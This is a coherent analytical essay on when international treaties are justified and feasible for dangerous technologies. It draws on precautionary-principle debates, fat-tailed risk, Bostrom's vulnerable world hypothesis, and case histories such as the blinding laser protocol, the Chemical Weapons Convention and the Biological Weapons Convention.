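Due diligence is a duty to take care, so a state that has made reasonable efforts does not breach it just because an accident happens. But meeting its usual domestic standards is not automatically enough. In the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, over warships that British yards had built for the Confederacy, Britain argued that due diligence meant the care governments ordinarily take in domestic matters. The tribunal leaned towards a stricter American definition and criticised Britain for overlooking its duty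 to amend inadequate laws. After a fire at a Sandoz warehouse near Basel poisoned the Rhine in 1986, Switzerland acknowledged that it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry carefully enough.

The articles' focus on physical consequences limits their use as a model for new technologies. The Commission left out harm from monetary or social policies to keep the subject manageable, and it also required the activity itself to have a physical quality. It is unclear whether running software would count as such an activity, even if it opened the gates of a foreign dam.

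The articles are also not a treaty. Pemmaraju, who led the Commission's later work on the subject, recounts in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) that the General Assembly merely took note of them. States still disagree about the details of the customary duty behind the articles, which Sulyok applies to aerosol injection. During the drafting, developing countries worried that they would have to answer for risks that only a foreign company understood, as with Union Carbide's plant at Bhopal in India. A government that hosts a foreign company's data centre could make the same complaint.

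### When the worst case should decide

Reasonable care may not be enough if an accident could kill millions. Sunstein (2006) argued in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* that regulators should take special precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. One reason is that people can fail to appreciate the expected value of an enormous loss. A one-in-10,000 chance of killing 100 million people amounts to 10,000 deaths on average, but it is easy to dismiss because it will probably never happen. Politicians also have an incentive to delay when the benefits of precaution may come only after they have left office. Finally, regulators sometimes face Knightian uncertainty, meaning they cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes.

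The principle has weaker and stronger versions. The weakest only requires regulators to count the full expected loss. A stronger version adds a margin, much as people pay extra for insurance, because a catastrophe could also destroy the institutions survivors would need to recover. The strongest is the maximin rule, under which regulators choose the option with the least bad worst case.

Maximin can give foolish advice. If a ban guarantees a gain of 10, while permission would bring either a gain of 1,000 or a loss of 20, the rule always picks the ban. In *Maximin*, a later article, Sunstein rejects it as a general guide but finds it attractive under any of four conditions:

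- The worst case is very bad and not improbable.
- The worst case is highly improbable, but so bad that preventing it is still worth the cost on average.
- The probabilities have a "fat tail", meaning that extreme outcomes are more likely than they would be under a normal bell curve.
- Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies preventing the worst case when it is fairly likely or its expected loss is very high. How likely it has to be depends on the size of the loss and how much prevention would cost. Maximin adds to this analysis only when the distribution of losses has fat tails or the probabilities are unknown.

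In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, which mentions AI as a possible example of such uncertainty, Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst case may impose high costs, sacrifice large benefits or "miracles", or create uncertain risks of its own. These objections are weaker against a narrow treaty, such as a ban on making mirror bacteria.

### Fat tails

The economist Martin Weitzman made the best-known argument about fat tails in a 2009 paper on catastrophic climate change. In a thin tail, the chance of a loss falls at least exponentially as the loss grows, so the worst outcomes soon stop mattering. In a fat tail, the chance falls more slowly. The invented figures below show two technologies with the same chance of killing a million people.

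| Deaths | Chance, thin tail | Expected deaths | Chance, fat tail | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 10% | 100,000 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 2 million | 1% | 20,000 | 5% | 100,000 |
| 4 million | 0.01% | 400 | 2.5% | 100,000 |
| 8 million | 0.000001% | Less than 1 | 1.25% | 100,000 |

With the thin tail, the first three rows account for almost all the expected deaths. With the fat tail, every doubling of the death toll adds another 100,000 expected deaths, so the total depends on the largest death toll the analyst includes. Thirteen doublings take the death toll from one million to about eight billion, which is nearly everyone alive, and bring the total to 1.4 million expected deaths, about twelve times the total for the thin tail.

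Weitzman argued that fat tails are normal for poorly understood risks. Extreme events are rare, so past data contain few of them, and researchers cannot be sure how widely outcomes are spread. Allowing for that uncertainty makes the tail fatter, even if the true distribution has thin tails. Weitzman also assumed that a further loss hurts more when people are already poor. Under these assumptions, which lead to what he called the dismal theorem, the expected loss of welfare can become infinite, and society should be willing to pay almost anything to reduce the risk. He did not take the infinity literally, but saw it as a warning that the answer depends heavily on how an analyst limits the worst loss, for example by putting a finite value on human survival.

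William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and people's aversion to extreme losses grows without limit. If their aversion did grow that way, society would give up nearly everything to remove even a minute chance of extinction by an asteroid, and no society behaves like that. He also argued that governments can learn and change course before the worst happens. Weitzman answered in 2011 that the climate responds slowly, so governments might learn of the danger too late.

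Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the assumptions. A finite limit removes it, as the size of the world's population does in the example. But two technologies that look alike in the first row still differ twelvefold, which is a good reason to study the extremes before deciding how much precaution to take.

Learning has also reduced uncertainty about climate change. From the studies available in 2009, Weitzman inferred about a 5 per cent chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by more than 7°C. By 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that the warming would very likely be between 2°C and 5°C. Scientists narrowed the estimate partly by studying ancient climates and the warming that had already occurred, but a new technology may offer no comparable record.

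### Disasters without a second chance

No agreed number of deaths defines a catastrophe, although some recent AI laws set one for their own purposes. Wilson's *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* proposes a precautionary treaty on bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. It cites a rule of thumb that 10,000 deaths would be too few for a global catastrophe and 10 million would be enough. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people in more than a dozen countries, falls between these figures.

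Existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, exceed all these figures. Bostrom's 2002 objection to trial and error is about these risks. Even a clean record is weak evidence of safety, because any species able to examine its record must have survived so far.

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from ordinary household materials. Physicists could not have known in advance that a bomb would require rare and expensive materials, and once they had published the method, nobody could have taken the knowledge back.

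Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population (more than 1.2 billion people today), or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom does not claim to have proved the hypothesis. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The comparison explains the danger well, but it is not evidence of how many black balls there are, or whether there are any.

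The argument against trial and error is stronger, but it applies only where no smaller failure can come before the catastrophic one. Engineers can often learn from a partial test or a near miss. A laboratory leak that infects three people also serves as a warning, if the pathogen does not spread further.

When a safe trial is impossible, people have to rely on theory. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it could not. In 1954, American scientists predicted that a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll would yield about 6 megatons. They had misjudged how one form of lithium would react, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. A similar mistake in the 1945 calculation could have led to human extinction. Calculation is necessary for such risks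 but not always sufficient, which supports independent checks and a wide margin of safety before anyone goes ahead.

### Surveillance as a remedy

If one person with household materials could destroy a city, punishment after the fact would not be much use. Bostrom therefore considers a surveillance system in which everyone would have to wear cameras and microphones, and officials could intervene before an attack. He acknowledges the dangers of such a system and treats the protection it offers as a reason in its favour that other reasons could outweigh.

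Thierer replies that such surveillance could itself be a catastrophe, and quotes an analyst who calls global totalitarianism "its own existential risk". He adds that the surveillance might not work, because rogue governments and criminals would evade it. It could also discourage useful research, since the science behind harmful and protective inventions is largely the same. That would undermine another of Bostrom's proposals, to slow dangerous technologies while speeding up those that reduce risk.

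This is a serious objection, and it illustrates Sunstein's warning that precautions can create uncertain risks. A worldwide police state might be as hard to reverse as many of the disasters it was meant to prevent. But Thierer's worst case would fail his own five-part test. Global totalitarianism is neither highly probable nor immediate, and much of the harm would be to liberty, which is not physical. Thierer could answer that the test applies to restrictions on innovation, and that whoever proposes the surveillance has the burden of proof. Even so, he gives weight to an unlikely disaster because it would be so bad, and Bostrom asks us to treat dangerous technologies the same way.

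Most global dangers do not force a choice between the two disasters. The case for watching everybody depends on a weapon that almost anybody could make. Nuclear inspectors visit reactors and enrichment plants, and they can ignore private homes because nobody enriches uranium at home. Thierer himself thinks three milder measures on Bostrom's list might have merit, at least for killer robots: restricting access to key materials, raising the chance of catching wrongdoers, and assessing risks more carefully.

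Synthetic biology is closer to the hard case. Wilson notes that people can order custom DNA online, and that the machines that make it have appeared on eBay. A treaty could require suppliers to check each order against a list of dangerous sequences, so that governments would monitor a limited number of companies instead of every biologist. But screening orders would not stop somebody who owned a machine, unless the machine blocked those sequences.

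## A definable use, cross-border effects and willing states

To justify a treaty, a technology must cause grave harm, the drafters must be able to separate its dangerous use from the harmless ones, and states must be unable to deal with the danger by acting alone. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year, but a government can prevent many of the deaths in its own country with speed limits, seat-belt laws and safer roads, whatever its neighbours do. Even when these conditions are met, a treaty will achieve little unless enough of the important states prefer the rule to the weapon or profit they would give up.

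### Separating the use from the technology

By 1995 armies relied on lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, so a ban on all military lasers had no chance. States instead agreed on the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), the fourth protocol to a 1980 framework treaty on inhumane weapons. It prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if the weapons have other combat functions. It also prohibits states from transferring such weapons to anyone.

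The negotiators argued over the word "specifically". In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, Doswald-Beck (1996) recounts that France took it to mean "exclusively", while Britain preferred "primarily". Under the French reading, a manufacturer could have escaped the ban by giving the weapon a second function. Doswald-Beck, a lawyer for the ICRC, attended the talks. The ICRC persuaded delegates to state that the ban applied even if blinding was only one of a weapon's functions. Nobody proposed a technical description, such as a limit on power or wavelength.

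The protocol leaves a good deal legal:

- Armies may go on using range-finders and other ordinary military lasers even if these sometimes blind people by accident. They must take "all feasible precautions" against this, including training.
- They may use dazzlers, which blind people temporarily. But a laser that dazzles at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one.
- They may use lasers against optical equipment.
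- States may make and stockpile blinding lasers. Ten states wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would need verification measures, which there was no time to negotiate.

The exception for optical equipment is the weakest part of the ban. A laser that damages a camera will pass through binoculars and blind the person using them. Doswald-Beck sensibly argues that such blinding is deliberate and therefore illegal, but an army could still claim that it was aiming at the lens. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) reports that campaigners thought the exception amounted to not regulating the weapons at all.

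Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1973. When it tried again in 1986, most governments thought the weapons were science fiction, and those that knew they were real often argued that it was kinder to blind a soldier than to kill one. In spring 1995, a Chinese company offered for sale a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes, and the US Army was about to buy one that fitted on a rifle. Governments could now see that the weapons were real, but no army depended on them yet.

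In January 1995 the United States was the only country to oppose a protocol on blinding laser weapons outright. Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defense secretary in July. The Pentagon reversed its position on 1 September, six weeks before the conference adopted the text. A Pentagon official told Arkin that blinding made many people uncomfortable and met "no ascertainable military requirements". The Pentagon also cancelled the rifle laser, which it had expected to cost $250 million, even though the manufacturer described it as a weapon against optical equipment.

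The ban on blinding lasers came before the weapons were widely used. When the protocol came into force in July 1998, the ICRC went slightly too far in saying that this was the first time since 1868 that states had outlawed a weapon before its deployment on the battlefield (statement reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force*, 1998). Britain had put a dazzling laser on warships in the early 1980s, and American troops took two types of laser weapon to the Gulf War but did not use them. Ratnasabapathy's *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (1995) describes an American soldier who lost his sight in that war after a flash from an Iraqi bunker, and whom the ICRC considered one of the first known victims. China, Russia and the United States have all since joined the protocol.

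### Banning a purpose

The same chemical can be a weapon and a raw material, so design doesn't reliably distinguish chemical weapons from other chemicals. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore defines a chemical weapon by its intended use, a rule called the general purpose criterion. Any toxic chemical, or ingredient for making one, is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps only types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons.

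A laboratory that keeps ten grams of nerve agent to test gas masks can satisfy both parts of the rule, but ten tonnes is far more than that purpose could plausibly require. The criterion also allows a substance to be legal in one setting and illegal in another. For example, police may use tear gas on rioters, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans new poisons as soon as somebody makes them for a forbidden purpose. It did not list the Novichok nerve agents when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, but the weapon was already illegal because of its purpose. The convention's members added the Novichoks to the list in 2019.

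Verification is harder, since inspectors cannot see intentions. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which monitors compliance, looks at substances, quantities and equipment. It concentrates on three lists of chemicals, called schedules:

| Schedule | Example | Peaceful use | Main controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Almost none | A state may hold no more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals together |
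| 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | States declare plants that handle more than 1 tonne a year; inspections begin above 10 tonnes |
| 3 | Phosgene | Plastics | States declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year; inspections begin above 200 tonnes |

The quantity of a chemical gives inspectors some evidence of its purpose. If a factory says it makes ink but buys ten times as much thiodiglycol as its ink requires, it has to account for the rest. The thresholds also mean that the OPCW does not have to inspect every business that handles chemicals.

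This system works less well for common substances that are on no schedule, because the criterion prohibits far more than inspectors can check. Chlorine, for example, purifies drinking water, and no inspectorate could follow every cylinder. OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018 and killed 43 people, but they could establish this only afterwards. Syria lost some of its membership rights for its violations (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Members can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state at short notice, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

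The alternative is to define the weapon technically, which makes compliance easier to check but leaves gaps. The 1899 declaration on poison gas covered only projectiles, so the Germans at Ypres released chlorine from cylinders. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth 2022) concludes from such cases that an early ban is more likely to last if it refers to a weapon's intended effect rather than to technical details that may change.

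States can also agree that a use is wrong and still fail to define it. In 2001 the UN began work on a convention against cloning human beings. Hardly any government wanted cloned babies. But some would accept only a ban that also covered cloning embryos for medical research, while others wanted to protect that research. Marchant (2016), in *International Coordination of Human Gene Editing Regulation*, lists scope among the main points of disagreement, along with duration and enforcement. The talks failed, and in 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

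AI raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Scharre and Lamberth point out that "no AI" could never be as clear a rule as "no gas", because people disagree about what AI is and most of its military uses are mundane, such as predicting when an engine will need repair. They compare a ban on military AI to a pledge in the late nineteenth century to fight without industrial technology, which states could not have kept, although they did ban exploding bullets.

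### What states cannot solve alone

Even a well-defined use may not need a treaty. In *Soft law*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Gary Marchant and Braden Allenby of Arizona State University argue that countries have at least ten reasons to harmonise their rules on a technology, and that the reason should determine the method. They consider treaties too costly and difficult for most technologies, and favour standards, codes of conduct and regular discussion between regulators.

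The first six reasons in the table are those Marchant gave for gene editing. The seventh comes from a talk described in The Regulatory Review's *Addressing the International Legal Challenges of Genetic Engineering*. The judgements about soft law are not Marchant's.

| Reason to harmonise | Is soft law enough? |
| --- | --- |
| Equal protection for people in every country | Usually, because each state can protect its own population |
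| Less medical tourism | Usually, because the risk falls mainly on patients who chose to travel |
| Consistent requirements for companies and scientists | Yes, because they benefit from following a common standard |
| Fewer trade disputes | Often, because existing trade treaties can refer to voluntary standards |
| Shared work among regulators | Yes, because each regulator saves money |
| No "race to the bottom" or "risk havens" | Often not, because a state can attract business by staying out |
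| No effects on countries that did not consent | Not if the harm is serious, because the state that causes it may have little reason to stop |

Soft law is enough when a state has nothing to gain by breaking a rule that others follow. Similarly, a company that ignores a common format for medical data mainly inconveniences itself. Soft law is much less reliable when each state does best by letting the others show restraint. Suppose each of ten states would lose 3 units by giving up a dangerous use, and each state's restraint would bring 1 unit of benefit to each of the ten, including itself. A state that gave up the use would lose 2 units on balance, whatever the others did, even though each state would gain 7 if all ten gave it up.

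| What happens | Result for one state |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody gives up the use | 0 |
| It gives up the use alone | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| All ten give it up | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| The other nine give it up and it does not | 9 |

All ten states are better off with universal restraint than with none, but each would gain another 2 by staying out. A declaration leaves that incentive in place, but a treaty can remove it by imposing a loss of more than 2 on any state that stays out. The Montreal Protocol, for example, restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has similar rules for some chemicals. If the burden of restraint were only 0.5, each state would gain by restraining itself alone, and none would need a treaty.

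Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet during the First World War after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers they caught with it. Germany needed nobody's agreement, because giving up the bayonet protected its own men. But a government that gives up autonomous weapons does not protect its soldiers from anyone else's. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, argues that no state can achieve limits on such weapons alone, and that an American directive on keeping command of them does nothing to stop their spread.

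Marchant's example of an effect without consent is a baby engineered to resist HIV. The altered gene could pass to descendants worldwide, and their governments would have had no say. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies with edits meant to give similar resistance, and China sent him to prison for three years. The example satisfies the cross-border condition in principle, but a change in a few children would take many generations to spread widely, so other states would have time to respond. The case for a treaty is much stronger for a gene drive, a genetic change that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, because mosquitoes carrying one could spread it across a border within a few seasons.

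National law has advantages too. Marchant notes that countries have different ethical norms and can learn from each other's experiments with regulation. He quotes the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who wrote in 2002 that regulation in a globalised world has to be global to work, yet must begin at national level. Marchant worries that national rules can then become entrenched and inconsistent, as they did with genetically modified crops, making a later international agreement harder. That is a good reason for governments to consult early, but it does not by itself show that they need a treaty.

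### When states prefer the rule

Most research on whether states will accept a rule concerns weapons. The legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof each studied past attempts at arms control. Watts identified six factors that affect whether states manage to regulate a weapon, and Crootof identified eight that affect whether a ban succeeds. Scharre and Lamberth built on both, asking whether states want a limit (desirability) and whether they could make it work (feasibility).

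| Question | Watts | Crootof | Scharre and Lamberth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How useful is the weapon? | Effectiveness; how widely armies have deployed it | Proven usefulness; whether it is the only way to achieve something | Military value, the most important factor |
| How objectionable is it? | Wounds that army doctors cannot readily treat; notoriety | Unnecessary suffering; inability to spare civilians; public campaigns | "Perceived horribleness" |
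| Does it upset the balance of power? | Disruptiveness, though attempts at control rarely succeed | No separate factor | Counted as part of horribleness |
| Is it new? | Novelty, with a mixed record | No separate factor | Easier to give up, but harder to assess |
| Is the rule clear? | No separate factor | A narrow, clear ban; an earlier rule on the weapon | A simple line; earlier success with similar weapons |
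| Can states keep the rule and check on each other? | No separate factor | No separate factor | Capacity to comply and to verify |
| Who has to join? | No separate factor | How many states support it; which ones | How few states it needs |

In all three accounts, usefulness matters most. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, but the states that have them consider them indispensable. Chemical weapons have some military value, if only because soldiers fight badly in gas masks, but most governments have decided that this value doesn't outweigh the suffering and the risk of retaliation. Blinding lasers were an easy case because an army could get much the same effect from a dazzler.

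Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans have usually lasted better than rules allowing a weapon against some targets but not others. In the 1930s, for example, the naval powers agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship before putting its crew and passengers in safety. But submarines had no room for these people and were easy to attack on the surface, so in wartime navies soon abandoned the rule. The main exceptions to this pattern are complicated treaties between two countries, such as the Cold War missile limits, which governed numbers in peacetime rather than conduct in battle.

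All these factors come from cases whose outcome was already known, which makes them look more predictive than they are. If a ban holds, nobody finds out how useful the weapon would have been, so people may conclude that it was never much use. Military value can also change. In 2022 Scharre and Lamberth counted the mine ban among the successes, but in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave it because they feared Russia, which had never joined. The withdrawals fit another of Scharre and Lamberth's findings, that states' restraint depends mainly on whether they expect the enemy to hold back too.

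They also conclude that an agreement's legal status has "little to no bearing on its success". States broke binding rules on gas in the First World War, while the Australia Group, an informal arrangement, has coordinated its members' controls on exports useful for chemical and biological weapons since 1985. If this is right, it weakens the case for any treaty, but the comparison is between different kinds of task. The Australia Group consists of governments that already wanted the controls. An inspector who wants to enter a rival's factory needs that rival's consent, which states have rarely given except in a binding agreement. Legal status probably matters more for the inspections and penalties that support a promise than for the promise itself.

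### Commercial technologies

When the use is commercial, governments must give up profit as well as military advantage, and companies may know more about the technology than officials do. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with four technologies that governments have tried to govern since 1945. The first three columns of the table below give the report's ratings.

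| Technology | Security or safety risk | High barriers to developing it | Physical assets to control | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Treaties and inspections; ten states have built or acquired the bomb |
| Internet | No | Falling over time | Yes | Private bodies set open standards |
| Encryption | Yes | No | No | American export controls failed to stop its spread |
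| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | Yes | Scientists' moratorium worked in the 1970s; agreement later weakened |

The ratings simplify a lot. The "no" for the internet describes its early years, before anyone could attack a power grid through it. The report also treats genetic engineering separately from biological weapons, which makes genetic engineering look easier to govern than it is.

Encryption is the most useful case for the profit condition. From the 1970s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Banks and online shops later needed it, foreign companies sold it, and anyone could copy the software. American firms lost business, while determined users abroad got strong encryption anyway. The restrictions also left security weaknesses in products that had to support a deliberately weakened export version. In 1996 a National Academies report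 concluded that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages, and the government removed most of the controls within a few years.

One state's inability to solve a problem alone does not mean that states together could solve it. The United States acted alone and failed, but even under a treaty, other governments would have had to hold back their own banks and software companies, and people could still have copied the code.

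Genetic engineering shows that scientists do not always need a law to hold back from risky research together. In the 1970s they suspended certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared that altered microbes might cause cancer. Vermeer cites an account that every academic and industrial laboratory observed the pause. About 140 people, mostly scientists but also lawyers, journalists and officials, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on conditions for resuming the work. The researchers were few, their concern was a technical safety problem, and the pause was temporary. Later calls to stop editing human embryos faced ethical disagreements, a larger field and more commercial interest.

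Vermeer's conclusion for AI depends on how the technology develops. If AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, something like the International Atomic Energy Agency may suit it. If the risks are minimal, governments could leave most of the rules to private bodies, as they did with the internet. If AI is dangerous but easy to build, Vermeer prefers the genetic model to the encryption one and warns against controls that set security against economic strength. This is a reasonable guide to which institutions might work, but it is less helpful for a treaty on one use, because a single AI model can have some uses that resemble nuclear technology and others that resemble the internet.

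### The cheating objection

Sceptics can reply that states that seem willing may only be pretending. The standard example is the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons and has a purpose criterion much like the one for chemicals, but it has no inspectorate. Inspectors would also learn less from quantities than they do with chemicals, because a laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from one vial.

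The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three sponsors, but it secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian enterprise. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992.

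Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential, but states have not been willing to add it to the convention. They spent years negotiating an inspection system, and in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, partly because inspectors might expose companies' trade secrets.

Trager replies that arms control matters even when states violate it. Only one state, Syria, had recently claimed to possess biological weapons, and a scientist who worked on them could not admit it to colleagues. This secrecy makes it harder to recruit people, publish results or threaten an enemy openly. Trager concludes that biological weapons probably influence world affairs much less than they otherwise would, but adds that nobody can be very certain what states would have built without the convention.

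Part of this evidence is weak, because a ban gives violators a reason to stay silent. The number of states that admit to having a weapon is therefore a poor guide to how many have it. The Soviet case even suggests that a treaty can encourage cheating, since a secret arsenal is more useful when rivals have disarmed. The better part of the reply is that the breach did limited harm to the states that complied. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, because it thought they were of little use to a country with nuclear weapons. It would probably have stayed without them whether or not the Soviet Union signed.

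The acceptable risk of cheating therefore depends on how much an honest member stands to lose. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state compared with having no treaty, and that the state loses 10 if its rival cheats undetected. The treaty is worth joining as long as the chance of undetected cheating is below one half. If such cheating would cost the state 90, the chance must be below one in ten. A weak treaty may be acceptable for a weapon of doubtful value, but a treaty on a decisive weapon needs inspections good enough to make cheating unlikely. Similarly, Trager expects states to find autonomous weapons more useful than chemical or biological ones, so monitoring would matter more, but some states are unlikely to accept monitoring intrusive enough to work.

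### Justified and feasible

A treaty is justified if states would be better off with it than without it, given the harm, the benefits they would give up and what they could achieve alone. It is feasible if the states that matter would accept it, comply with it and be able to check each other's compliance. Cross-border effects bear mainly on whether a treaty is justified, and states' willingness mainly on whether it is feasible. How clearly the dangerous use can be separated from harmless ones affects both, because a vague definition restricts harmless uses and makes the rule easier for states to evade.

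People often confuse whether a treaty is justified with whether governments will agree to it. A campaigner may assume that a terrible danger will persuade governments to act, and a diplomat may conclude from a rival's refusal that the treaty was a bad idea. The case for banning blinding lasers was about as strong in January 1995 as it was in October, but the ban's chances were much worse in January because the United States still opposed it.

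Many successful bans cover weapons that were not especially effective, as Scharre and Lamberth acknowledge, so a government that pursued only feasible treaties would also tend to restrict the uses that matter least. If a treaty looks justified but not yet feasible, governments can work on the obstacle. They can fund verification research if cheating is the problem, narrow the definition if the treaty would sacrifice civilian benefits, or, as Trager suggests for autonomous weapons, offer security guarantees to states that fear falling behind.

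States may have to settle for less than a ban. Péczeli (2024) argues that arms control can help manage competition in emerging technologies but cannot limit their development. The blinding laser protocol only partly fits this argument, since it left laser research legal but the Pentagon cancelled a weapon that was ready for purchase.

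## Deciding before the danger is certain

Some irreversible harms cannot be fully proven until they have happened. Before then, scientists can explain how the harm could occur or forecast it, while governments still have time to act. A government that insists on firm proof may therefore get it only when it is too late for a treaty to help. The problem was mild with ozone, because the layer thinned gradually and most of it was still there when the proof arrived. An organism that multiplied in the wild might leave governments no time to act after the proof arrived.

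### Two readings of the criteria

Thierer's test can be read as requiring a harm to have all five properties at once, or as allowing severity to make up for low probability or distance in time. Suppose that "highly probable" means more likely than not, and that two technologies differ only in the size and likelihood of the harm. If all five properties are required, a technology with a 51 per cent chance of killing ten million people passes, while one with a 49 per cent chance of killing a billion fails, although its expected death toll is nearly 100 times higher.

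The joint reading's one real advantage is that it is hard to abuse, because imagining a bigger disaster does not lower the required probability. On the trade-off reading it does, so a campaigner for a treaty who raises the imagined death toll from a million to a billion cuts the required probability a thousandfold without learning anything about the technology.

A reasonable compromise is to set a minimum standard of evidence and, above it, let greater severity make up for weaker evidence. The relevant scientists should find the mechanism at least plausible before severity counts. This standard excludes invented dangers but does not require a harm to be likely or imminent.

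### The break-even rule

The trade-off reading can be written as a formula. Let p be the probability of the harm if there is no treaty, L the loss if it happens, and e the share of the risk that the treaty would remove. On average the treaty then prevents a loss of p × e × L. If it costs C, it is worth having when peL is greater than C, or

p > C/(eL).

With C = 1 and L = 1,000, a treaty that removes half the risk is worthwhile if the harm has more than a 0.2 per cent chance of happening. If the treaty removes only a twentieth of the risk, that chance must be more than 2 per cent.

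| Share of the risk removed (e) | Bar if the treaty costs 1 | Bar if it costs 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of it | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 2% | 20% |

C must include the benefits people give up, including the unseen ones Thierer stresses, as well as the money spent on inspectors. The term e accounts for Thierer's second hurdle, whether control would work. If important states ignore a treaty, e is low, and the harm must be much more probable to justify the treaty. If a treaty made matters worse, for instance by driving research into secret laboratories, e would be negative, and no probability of harm could justify it.

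Distance in time affects the decision only by changing L, the size of the loss. An economist who discounts future losses at 3 per cent a year would count a loss of 1,000 in fifty years as about 228 today, which raises the probability needed to justify action from 0.2 to about 0.9 per cent. The American officials who refused to discount deaths from ozone depletion would have left it at 0.2 per cent. A distant harm therefore needs at most a somewhat higher probability, whereas on the joint reading it fails outright.

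The rule treats a large loss as simply a multiple of a small one, so anyone who wants extra insurance against catastrophe would set a lower threshold. It also compares a treaty now with no treaty ever, so a government that could wait and learn more should add the option value of waiting, or of a temporary ban, to the comparison.

### False alarms and misses

A low threshold for action means many false alarms. If governments made treaties against 500 separate dangers, each with a 0.2 per cent chance of being real, they should expect 499 of the dangers never to appear. They would still break even, because the 500 treaties would cost 500 in total and the one against a real danger would prevent half of a loss of 1,000.

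Voters seem unlikely to put up with this. Successful prevention can also look just like a false alarm. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing computers before the year 2000, little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the repairs were necessary.

False alarms may be rarer than critics of precaution suppose. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms for a 2013 volume from the European Environment Agency, and judged only four to be clear cases of needless regulation. In most of the others, the risk was real or still in dispute, or nobody had regulated anything. Hansen and Tickner were sympathetic to precaution, and another judge might have found more than four. But they took their cases from critics' lists, which should have made false alarms easy to find.

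Better tests can reduce both kinds of error, but whether they should change the decision depends on how probable a danger must be to justify a treaty. Suppose a danger has a 1 per cent chance of being real, and a test detects 80 per cent of real dangers but gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of harmless technologies. The chance that the danger is real rises to about 7.5 per cent after a positive result and falls to about 0.22 per cent after a negative one. If the threshold for a treaty is 2 per cent, the treaty is justified only after a positive result. If the threshold is 0.2 per cent, the treaty is justified whatever the result, so there is no reason to delay it for this test.

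### When nobody knows the probability

One objection is that nobody can know p for a technology that does not exist yet. There are no past cases to count, and experts who agree on the science can give estimates of p that differ by a factor of a hundred, so the formula may only make a guess look precise.

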